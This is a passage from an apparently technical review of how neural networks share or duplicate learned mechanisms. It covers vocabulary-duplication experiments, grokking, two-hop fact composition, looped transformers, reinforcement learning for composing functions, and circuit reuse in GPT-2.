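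A model that shared everything could use what it learned from one vocabulary in all the others. A model that shared nothing would have to learn English *c* times. To see which was closer to the truth, Howe and Wingate compared the number of training steps that different models needed to reach the same loss on new text:

slowdown = (steps needed with *c* vocabularies) / (steps needed with one vocabulary)

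In the main example, a 41.9-million-parameter model took five times as long to learn with eight vocabularies as with one. Each vocabulary received an eighth of the text, so a model with ample capacity that learned them all separately should take about eight times as long. The slowdown increased with the number of vocabularies, and the final loss also increased at all six model sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. The extra vocabularies made the models larger, because each token needs its own weights where text enters and leaves the network. With eight vocabularies, the 41.9-million-parameter model grew to 159 million parameters but still did worse than with one.

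The higher final loss suggests that the copies competed for capacity in the rest of the network. Howe and Wingate tested this by training models on two vocabularies, with English in the first and English, Russian or random tokens in the second. When the second contained English or Russian, performance on the English in the first levelled off early. When it contained random tokens, which have little structure to learn and so took up little capacity, performance matched that of a model trained on one vocabulary.

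A network can avoid this inefficiency. In one test, Howe and Wingate gave all versions of each token, such as "apple", the same starting vector. The vectors could drift apart during training, but the model still learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary. In another test, they trained a model on one vocabulary and then copied its token weights to create two, four or eight vocabularies. After a brief rise in loss, the model returned to its original performance within 2% of the original number of training steps. The architecture could therefore hold a shared solution, and gradient descent kept that solution when training began near it but did not find it from unrelated starting vectors.

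#### Teaching the model that the vocabularies match

One possible remedy is to train the model on translations. Howe and Wingate included training examples that contained the same text twice, first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models quickly learned to predict the second copy almost perfectly, but in most cases this did not improve their predictions on ordinary text. Translation requires only a table of matching tokens and a way to copy the earlier text. A model can learn both and still use separate mechanisms to predict new text in each vocabulary.

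With eight vocabularies, translations helped if there were enough of them. In the model with about 1 billion parameters, the final loss was 0.35–0.44 higher than the single-vocabulary model's when translations made up a quarter of the data or less. When they made up half or more, this gap fell to 0.19–0.24. With two vocabularies, adding translations made the gap slightly larger.

A more direct remedy is to add a term to the training loss that rewards the model for representing the same text similarly in different vocabularies. For each text, the model's middle-layer activity had to be closer to its activity for the same text in another vocabulary than to its activity for 31 other texts. The table gives the results for a model with 14.7 million parameters. An extra loss of 0.42 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the single-vocabulary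 model does.

| Vocabularies | Extra loss with ordinary training | Extra loss with the alignment term | Share of the cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | About 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | About 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

With the alignment term, the model with eight vocabularies reached a lower loss than the model with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation. The result is consistent with the race model, in which a path that serves more tasks learns faster. But adding vocabularies also increases the capacity needed for separate copies, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

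Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, and the models processed only 64 tokens at a time. The design is also a deliberate worst case, because real languages share names, numbers and pieces of words, which could help a model match them up. Howe and Wingate looked for this effect in models with 87 to 620 million parameters trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia. A shared vocabulary gave only a small advantage over two separate ones. These runs were short, so the result mainly applies to early training.

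### Hidden processes that transformers keep apart

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) obtained a much more positive result in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated text from five simple random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They then replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer received only these tokens, with no indication that each one stood for five separate symbols.

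To predict the next token, a network has to track what the earlier tokens reveal about the state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. The network could keep five separate pairs, 10 numbers in all, or track every combination of states jointly, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. When the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well, so both give the same training loss.

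The transformer learned the compact form. By the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The information about each process also lay in its own nearly separate set of dimensions. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, but a network with 480 also learned the compact form, so lack of room does not explain the result. The vectors for individual tokens already had this structure before they entered the transformer's first layer.

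Shai and colleagues then made the compact form less accurate than the joint one by giving each token a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes. If a symbol looks implausible for one process, the whole token is more likely to be random, and the network should give the other four symbols less weight. Separate pairs of numbers cannot fully capture this connection. The network still learned the compact form first at every noise level, with its activity shrinking to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the activity later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved.

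This is reuse in one important sense, because each symbol of a three-symbol process appears in 144 different tokens and the network represents it in much the same way in all of them. But Shai and colleagues measured how the network's activity was arranged, not which weights produced it. Three of the five processes were of the same type, so a program could have tracked all three with one function. The experiment does not show whether the transformer did this or learned three similar mechanisms. The separate adders show that a network can divide a problem into sensible parts and still learn the same part more than once.

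### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training often produces "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network duplicates one concept across several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. For example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background.

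The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting any neuron's output at every pixel also produces an image, so researchers can see everything that neuron does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users picked their favourites from 15 images at a time, and a program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. Users could also start from images that others had published. Over many generations, this produced recognizable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted the networks behind these three pictures into a standard layered form that performed exactly the same computation. They then trained each architecture from new random weights, using gradient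 descent, to reproduce the same picture. As in the vocabulary experiment, they knew that the network could represent a well-organized solution.

The trained network's skull looks the same as the original, but the two networks' neurons produce very different patterns. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides of the face match only in the final output.

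Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the Picbreeder apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained skull network distorted the image and broke its symmetry. Some weights in the trained apple network changed the apple's size, but they also changed the stem.

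Since a feature can be a combination of neurons, Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main patterns of variation across each layer and changed weights in random combinations. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly in the first test, but the large difference between the two networks remained. Networks with a more conventional type of neuron were also disorganized.

#### How much the pictures can tell us

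Three pictures are a narrow basis for a claim about neural networks in general. Each network was trained on one image and had no other task in which a mechanism for symmetry would have been useful. Its loss depended only on the colours of the pixels, so treating the two halves of the skull as versions of one shape would not have lowered it. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls, which might lead to a common mechanism.

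The comparison also favours Picbreeder. People bred from pictures they liked, so a family of networks survived if small changes to the weights kept producing pictures that people liked. The comparison tests for almost the same property, because it changes weights and looks at the results. Human choice therefore probably explains some of the difference. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that used the same breeding algorithm with a fixed target image and no human users. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals, so aiming directly at one target may matter more than using gradient descent.

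Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human users. They examined the weights of one resulting network that drew a skull. Changing a weight usually altered the picture smoothly and left it recognizable as a skull, unlike in the network trained by gradient descent. But no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye. This suggests that breeding without people can produce some of the order found in the original Picbreeder skull network, although the new skull was cruder and they analysed only one.

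Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks if the loss asks for them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. At the same time, they trained the first network on a combined loss:

total loss = error on the task + *λ* × error in reconstructing the activity

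*λ* sets the strength of the second term. Like DreamCoder's objective, the sum rewards solutions that are both correct and compressible, but the compressibility is that of the network's activity rather than its weights. In successful runs, a network trained with this objective to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical neurons than one trained in the ordinary way. The result depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate. One version of the method produced many neurons with nearly the same pattern, so a network can become more regular and still contain a lot of duplication.

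### Grokking: from memorized answers to one procedure

In neural networks, the closest known equivalent of DreamCoder's refactoring is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Researchers usually study it in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 / 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training. In a typical run with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the network answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. For tens of thousands of steps after that, it got almost none of the other problems right. Its accuracy on them then rose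 rapidly and reached 99% after about 79,000 steps. Memorizing the training answers would not have solved these other problems, so the network must have learned a general procedure for division modulo 97.

The change is less sudden inside the network. Sheppard and colleagues cite an analysis by Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that learned modular addition. The regular patterns behind its general solution formed gradually, well before its score on new problems improved. According to Kumar and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues also raised the possibility of a "cleanup" period, in which training removes the memorized answers once the general procedure has formed.

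Weight decay makes this happen much sooner, probably because one procedure needs less total weight than thousands of stored answers. Sheppard and colleagues also tested their compression term, applied here to the network's attention. Each row of the table covers eight runs.

| Training method | Median steps to solve 99% of new problems | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weight decay nor compression | 1,255,000 | 8 |
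| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 |
| Compression | 11,000 | 6 |
| Weight decay and compression | 8,000 | 8 |

Rewarding compressible activity worked even better than weight decay in this setting, although the researchers tuned the compression method by trial and error. In some other versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also sped up learning, so some of the benefit may come simply from forcing activity into a few dimensions.

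Grokking shows that gradient descent can replace a working solution with a more efficient one long after the network has fitted the training data. Unlike DreamCoder's refactoring, however, it replaces stored answers within one task rather than merging working procedures from different tasks. The vocabulary experiment comes closer to testing that kind of merging, and in it the disadvantage of separate vocabularies usually persisted through a million training steps.

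### Why some networks share and others copy

Part of the difference comes from how the network receives its inputs. In the grokking experiments, every problem uses the same tokens in the same positions, so each example can train the same procedure. Giving matching tokens the same starting vectors had a similar effect in the vocabulary experiment. The two adders, however, had separate inputs and outputs, and the network had to learn how to bring the numbers together.

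However, tokens don't need to start with a common form for a network to find what they share. The 432 tokens in Shai and colleagues' experiment also began with unrelated vectors, yet the transformer learned which ones shared symbols. Those tokens appeared together in the same sequences, so the network could learn that two of them had similar effects on what came next. In the vocabulary experiment, a text in one vocabulary never contained tokens from another unless the researchers added translations. Each version of "apple" helped to predict a different set of tokens, and nothing in the ordinary data connected them. This resembles Schug and colleagues' theoretical result that a network can recover parts that work together only if its training tasks link the modules.

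Common words are not always enough either. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. They presented the facts in short biographies, in questions and answers, or in both, and tested how well the models could complete the biographies. The table gives the average over three runs.

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
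| Both formats, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models answered nearly all the questions correctly whenever their training data included questions. The question format appears to have taken up most of the models' capacity, although both formats contained the same facts and a shared store of those facts should have helped with the biographies. Using the same vocabulary in both formats made this interference worse.

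Limited capacity sometimes leads to more sharing. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in several different ways. Each new task had a fresh first layer, which could learn to undo the shuffling so that the later layers could work as before. The network still used mostly new weights until it ran out of them, and only then began to reuse old ones. When the researchers started each task with a strong bias towards the old weights, the network shared many more of them in the later layers. As with the copied starting vectors, the network could use a shared solution but did not do so by default. Limited capacity does not guarantee sharing, though, since even the smallest models in the vocabulary experiment did worse with each added vocabulary.

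The effect of weight decay also depends on other conditions. In the vocabulary experiment, it made almost no difference on its own. When translations made up three-quarters of the data, strong weight decay greatly reduced the disadvantage of having six vocabularies, but it had no effect with five. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, and their transformers still learned the compact form. Weight decay seems to help a network move towards a common solution when the data already make that solution reachable, but it does not reliably make it reachable by itself.

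The starting point can matter as much as any of these conditions. A model whose vocabularies began with matching vectors stayed ahead of one with unrelated vectors throughout training, although both saw the same kind of data and had the same training loss. Kumar and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Picbreeder skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical long before they resembled a face, so later features could build on that symmetry. These results fit the view that early learning determines which parts a network shares, and that later training changes this only under favourable conditions. If training always moved towards the shortest description, the starting point should matter less by the end.

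## Experiments on combining learned parts in new ways

A program can call a library function on that function's own output. For example, a lookup function can find Alice's son, Bob, and then take Bob as input to find his wife, Carol. A network may have learned both facts and still fail to chain them. Whether it succeeds depends on which layers store each fact and on how the first answer is represented when it reaches the second step.

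### Two lookups in one pass

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations, comparable to *son* or *wife*, to other entities chosen at random. The training data included all 40,000 resulting facts, along with 273,600 two-step questions and their answers. These questions drew on only 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared only as single facts. The network had to give the final answer without writing out the intermediate step.

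After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted over 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on new questions about the 95% had not passed 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy approached 100%, another case of grokking. On questions that combined two of the held-out facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used two methods to trace how the network answered. One was patching. The other, the logit lens, applies the network's final table of weights to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows what token the vector would predict at that point. For the input "Alice, son, wife", the computation runs as follows:

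1. In the layers up to the fifth, the network combines "Alice" with "son" and retrieves Bob. This happens at the position of the word "son".
2. At the position of "wife", the same layers have nothing to look up yet, so they carry the relation forward.
3. After layer 5, the vector at "son" represents Bob and the vector at "wife" still represents the relation.
4. The remaining layers bring Bob to the last position, combine him with "wife" and retrieve Carol.

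The lower layers store every fact. The upper layers store a second copy of each fact that served as a second step in the training questions. If "Bob's wife is Carol" never appeared in that role, nothing in training caused the upper layers to store it. On the questions the network got wrong, Wang and colleagues could still find Bob and the relation at layer 5, so the network had completed the first lookup, but its upper layers lacked the fact needed for the second.

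Memorizing every fact and every training answer would take 313,600 entries. Two stores of single facts take at most 80,000, and a program with one callable lookup would need 40,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that training moves towards the more compact of the available solutions, and stronger weight decay sped up the shift away from memorization. But gradient descent stopped at two stores because this architecture gives the upper layers no way to call the lower ones.

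A second task supports this explanation. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to tell which of two entities was older. Each comparison again required two facts, and the network again learned the general method only after grokking, but this time it also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the network can do both in the lower layers and compare the values in higher ones. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so both lookups can use the same stored facts. In program notation, the network could compute *compare*(*lookup*(A), *lookup*(B)) on held-out facts but not *lookup*(*lookup*(A)).

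Wang and colleagues' composition test used held-out facts for both steps, so it could not show which step caused the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with every combination of held-out and other facts across the two steps. The network could use a held-out fact in the first step, but only late in training. Its accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second step used one.

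Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the network represents Bob the same way regardless of which fact leads to him. They took the vector for Bob from another fact, such as "Dana's brother is Bob", and patched it into the question about Alice's son. Early in training, the swap usually ruined the answer. Later it usually didn't, and the success rate rose together with accuracy on new questions. This is the transfer test described earlier, and the gradual improvement shows that separate versions of the same intermediate result converged to a common format during training, even though the network still had two copies of the lookup.

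Zhang and colleagues could also explain why training on a single fact teaches the upper layers so little. When the question is "Bob, wife", the network has already produced a vector for Carol by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A fixed linear transformation reproduced almost everything they did. To make up for this, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the held-out single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the network had been failing rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-step questions.

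### Using the same layers twice

Looped transformers avoid the need for a second copy, because the layers that find Bob run again to find Carol. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the top four layers had the same weights as the bottom four. The network began to answer questions about held-out facts, though it learned this much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about the others. Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement and obtained these results:

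| Fact in the first step | Fact in the second step | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | Reaches 100% | 100% |
| Held out | Used in training questions | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in training questions | Held out | Near chance | 97% |
| Held out | Held out | Near chance | 84% |

On questions in ordinary language about real entities, two looped models scored 62% and 66% when both facts were held out.

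The loop also changed how the network represented intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for Bob after layer 5 with the vector for the word "Bob" after layer 1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. Because the same weights had to process both, training pushed the two vectors towards a common form.

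These results look much better than the 8.3% that Fu and colleagues' looped transformer scored on facts it had never combined. The difference probably comes from what the researchers held out. Zhang and colleagues held out 5% of the facts in a single network of entities, so most entities in those facts had also been intermediate answers in training questions. Fu and colleagues held out a separate group of entities, none of which had been an intermediate answer, so nothing had trained the transformer to put them into a form that the next pass could read. A loop lets a neural network reuse its lookup, but the network seems to learn the format for passing results partly one entity at a time.

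Running the same layers repeatedly can help a transformer combine facts in new ways when adding separate layers does not. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer block run twice with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation. The looped network learned to combine the held-out facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data, or about 2,000 when the block ran four times, while the ordinary network never did.

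Kohli and colleagues then tested longer chains, such as the employer of the sister of the wife of Alice's son. They started with short chains and added longer ones whenever the network reached 95% accuracy. One network, trained with a varying number of loops, took over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four relations, then reached 19 relations with comparatively little further training. After it had learned chains of 20, as few as 50 training steps on chains of 21 brought its accuracy above 90%. We would expect this pattern if the network had learned one procedure and was applying it more times, instead of learning each length separately.

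A network trained with eight loops on chains of up to 16 relations could also apply the procedure to chains of 24, provided it ran more loops at test time. With only eight loops, it could not handle chains longer than 16. Since it handled 16 relations in eight loops, each loop covered about two relations on average.

Unlike a function, which stops when it returns its result, a looped transformer has no natural stopping point. Kohli and colleagues found that the network favored the correct answer more strongly with each loop up to a point, then less strongly, so too many loops could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline. They also added a rule that stops the loop once the predictions are stable and confident, which let short chains use fewer loops than long ones.

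### Large language models without written steps

Commercial models have far more layers and far more varied training data than these small networks, so they may store copies of common facts at several depths. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a result that fits this explanation. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, failed to combine two of them in a single pass but could combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. The fact from original training had probably appeared in many contexts, including some where it was one step in a longer inference, while the invented facts appeared only in the fine-tuning data.

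Later models do better at combining facts they know. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, since he died at 86). In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing out any steps. Opus 4, an older model, answered 31% and 7%. Accuracy falls sharply from two steps to three, whereas a program can easily add another call.

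Models also struggle to combine facts that they don't have to recall from their weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts containing the birth years of three people, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Among models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text, only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. The task only required using the result of one lookup in another, which the models had barely begun to learn from general training.

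A correct answer also does not show that a model composed anything. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, treat a two-step question as *g*(*f*(*x*)). They confirmed that modern language models can often compute *z* = *f*(*x*) and *g*(*z*) separately but not *g*(*f*(*x*)). When the models succeeded, their internal activity showed two mechanisms, only one of which computed *f*(*x*) as an intermediate step. A success rate such as Gemini's 60% is therefore an upper limit on how often the model chained two lookups.

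### Writing the intermediate answer down

An ordinary transformer can get much of the benefit of a loop by writing the intermediate answer, "Bob", before the final one, because the next pass can then look up his wife in the lower layers. The model needs only one copy of the fact and can repeat the lookup as many times as it has room to write. The fine-tuned models that could not combine two invented facts in a single pass combined them with high accuracy when they wrote out the steps.

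Writing also solves the format problem, because a written "Bob" has the same starting vector as every other "Bob" in the training data, whatever mixture of activity produced it. Fu and colleagues repaired their looped transformer in a similar way. Replacing a tenth of the intermediate vector with the most likely word's usual vector more than tripled accuracy on the separate group of entities, to 25.9%. They then designed a network, DiscoLoop, that passes both kinds of vector from one loop to the next. It reached nearly perfect accuracy with much less training than other looped designs.

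Writing out steps requires a full pass through the network for every token, and the model has to commit to particular words. It also has to recognize that the problem should be split. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao et al., 2026) reports that training on written steps helps models learn to combine skills, not just produce correct answers. Written and internal steps can also work together. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two internal steps for each written one could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same length of text.

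### Training a model to combine skills

A model that can write out its steps must still learn when and in what order to use each skill. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning can teach this. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

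Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave the functions meaningless names, such as *func_16*. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model was given the function's code and produced worked solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the code removed, so that it had to recall what each function did from its name alone.

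In the second stage, the model trained on pairs of functions and received a reward only for a correct final string. The training pairs came from one group of functions and the test compositions from another. The model had already learned the test functions, much as Wang and colleagues' network had learned its held-out facts, but it had never trained on combining them. For comparison, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to single functions. They also tried rejection fine-tuning on pairs, repeatedly training the model on its own correct solutions.

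| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from about 1% to 15%. The model that practised single functions had learned the parts, since it solved about 90% of single-function problems. But on three-function problems, more than half of its answers left out the composition, for example by applying one function and stopping, and most of the rest combined the functions incorrectly. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers left out the composition, and the most common failure, at 55% of answers, was a mistake in carrying out a single function.

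Those mistakes still limit how many functions the model can combine. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 73% of three-function problems, not 27%. Part of the gap may come from longer inputs. The first stage used strings of three to ten letters, but some functions repeat or mirror their input, so the next function can receive a much longer string than it did in training.

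On five-function problems, the advantage from reinforcement learning grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to give answers it could already find with enough attempts, as critics argue, the advantage should shrink as the original model gets more tries. It did shrink on two-function problems.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from a few given ones, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, though none of the reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model that had the same training on strings but had not learned the basics of Countdown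 failed completely. The model transferred a general habit of splitting a problem and following it through, which helped only where it already had the parts.

#### Replications and challenges

Later studies also found that practising parts separately is rarely enough. Before Yuan and colleagues' study, *OMEGA* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to pairs of mathematical skills. Models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same asymmetry: training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably help with composed tasks.

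Studies agree less on whether a model must see worked examples of composition before reinforcement learning begins. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports Yuan and colleagues. A small Llama model that first learned the separate skills, then practised combining them with reinforcement learning, reached 37% on the study's hardest test. Starting with worked examples of composition gave better results on familiar kinds of combination but generalized less well to new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite in a task that chained problems in modular arithmetic and similar number systems. Although the model could do each part, reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier supervised data had included some two-part examples.

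The difficulty of the first compositions may explain much of this conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of parts, which their model could already solve some of the time, while *Select and Improve* began with chains of three to five. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. With that many, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will produce at least one correct answer on 81% of problems, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will do so on only 1.6%.

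*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests fairly directly whether a model can learn to compose functions through reinforcement learning alone. When reinforcement learning started immediately on chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a short period of supervised practice with compositions, the model began at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of functions, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%, so most of the gain came from the supervised practice. These results are consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning can extend composition, but the starting point matters much more than Yuan and colleagues' headline result suggests.

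*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reached a similar conclusion with a small transformer that learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance at first, but the gains then levelled off, as in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Reinforcement learning had this effect only when the original training had organized the basic operations into procedures as well as exposing the model to them.

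Models can also combine learned parts in some arrangements but not others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that they were reusing the smaller calculations. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side, as in 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)), whereas a program can call a function equally well on either side of a minus sign.

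### Networks with explicit libraries

Earlier researchers tried to guarantee reuse by building the library into the system. *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (2016) introduced Neural Terpret, which combines small neural networks with a program interpreter that gradient descent can train. Gradient descent works by making small changes, but an ordinary interpreter uses definite values and has no step partway between, say, adding and subtracting. Neural Terpret therefore replaces each whole number with a set of probabilities. A variable might be 90% likely to be 3 and 10% likely to be 8, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the result.

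One of its neural functions could turn a picture of a digit into a number, which the program could then use in arithmetic. Because the function has a defined input and output, other programs can call it too. But people had to write the interpreter, decide which variables and instructions were available, and set the range of each number. Gradient descent chose from these instructions and trained the neural functions.

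*HOUDINI* (2018) removed some of this work by using symbolic search, like DreamCoder's, to find the structure of each program, while gradient descent trained the neural networks inside it. Every function had a type specifying what it accepted and returned, including the dimensions of its lists of numbers, so the search could discard any program whose parts did not fit together. The system could transfer high-level modules from one task to another, learn new tasks from a few examples, and keep earlier learning from making a new task harder. People still had to supply the programming language and the type system, which together determined where one part ended and the next began.

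Types only partly address the problem found in the looped transformers. The output vector of Fu and colleagues' first loop had the right dimensions for the second, so a dimension check would have accepted it, even though the second loop could not use it properly.

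## Shared mechanisms found in trained language models

Standard language models have no built-in library, but researchers have found mechanisms in several trained models that each do the same job in different tasks. Some copy a word from earlier in the text, some add two numbers, and some track the distance to a target length. Models that write code also represent what a program should compute in a way that works across programming languages.

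### Choosing which word to copy

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. The other described three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. The researchers traced the model's computation on both tasks with path patching, which changes one component's output but lets the change reach only a chosen later component.

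In the name task, the main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Meanwhile, a negative mover head attends to "John" and lowers its score.

In the colour task, largely the same heads first detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and largely the same mover heads copy "blue" at the end. The middle step uses a different group of heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers. These direct the mover heads towards the right object instead of away from the wrong one.

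The researchers took the most important 2% of heads for each task, which gave 32 heads in total. Of these, 25 (78%) served both tasks. Only the name task used the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the colour task used the three content gatherers. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. The circuit for completing a range of years with a later year had 18 components, of which the name task used three and the colour task four. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, of which four, all mover heads, also served the name and colour tasks.

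GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours in the question, so its errors came from choosing the wrong one. Inhibition heads help with this choice in the name task, but in the colour task they spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

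The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the higher score does not mean the model became better at the task. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Nobody altered them directly, but they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. So the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works in the colour task as it does in the name task, even though the model does not make good use of it there.

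These results pass the overlap test, with the comparison tasks as the control. The repair nearly passes the transfer test, but the researchers set the heads' attention by hand instead of copying activity from the name task.

The overlap may shrink in larger models. For each task, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved the same way on the colour task, but other heads had larger direct effects there. A larger network has room for several heads that do the same job, so different tasks can rely on different copies. The comparison was preliminary and covered only the last step of the computation.

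#### The same circuit with different wording

A mechanism might also be specific to the wording that researchers used to find it. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small with the sentence "Mary was happy" added before John hands over the drink. Both names then appear twice, so a procedure that rules out every repeated name would rule out both. The model still favoured "Mary" over "John" by about eight to one.

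Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit for the new sentences and found all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The only additions were ten connections that carry information about the second "Mary". A version that mentioned Mary three times needed another ten. The circuit therefore passes the overlap test for variants of one task, which is less demanding than passing it for two different tasks.

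The study also found that, on the new sentences, the original circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. This happened because the circuit had no connections for a second "Mary", so testing it in isolation blocked the signal that would have made that name less likely.

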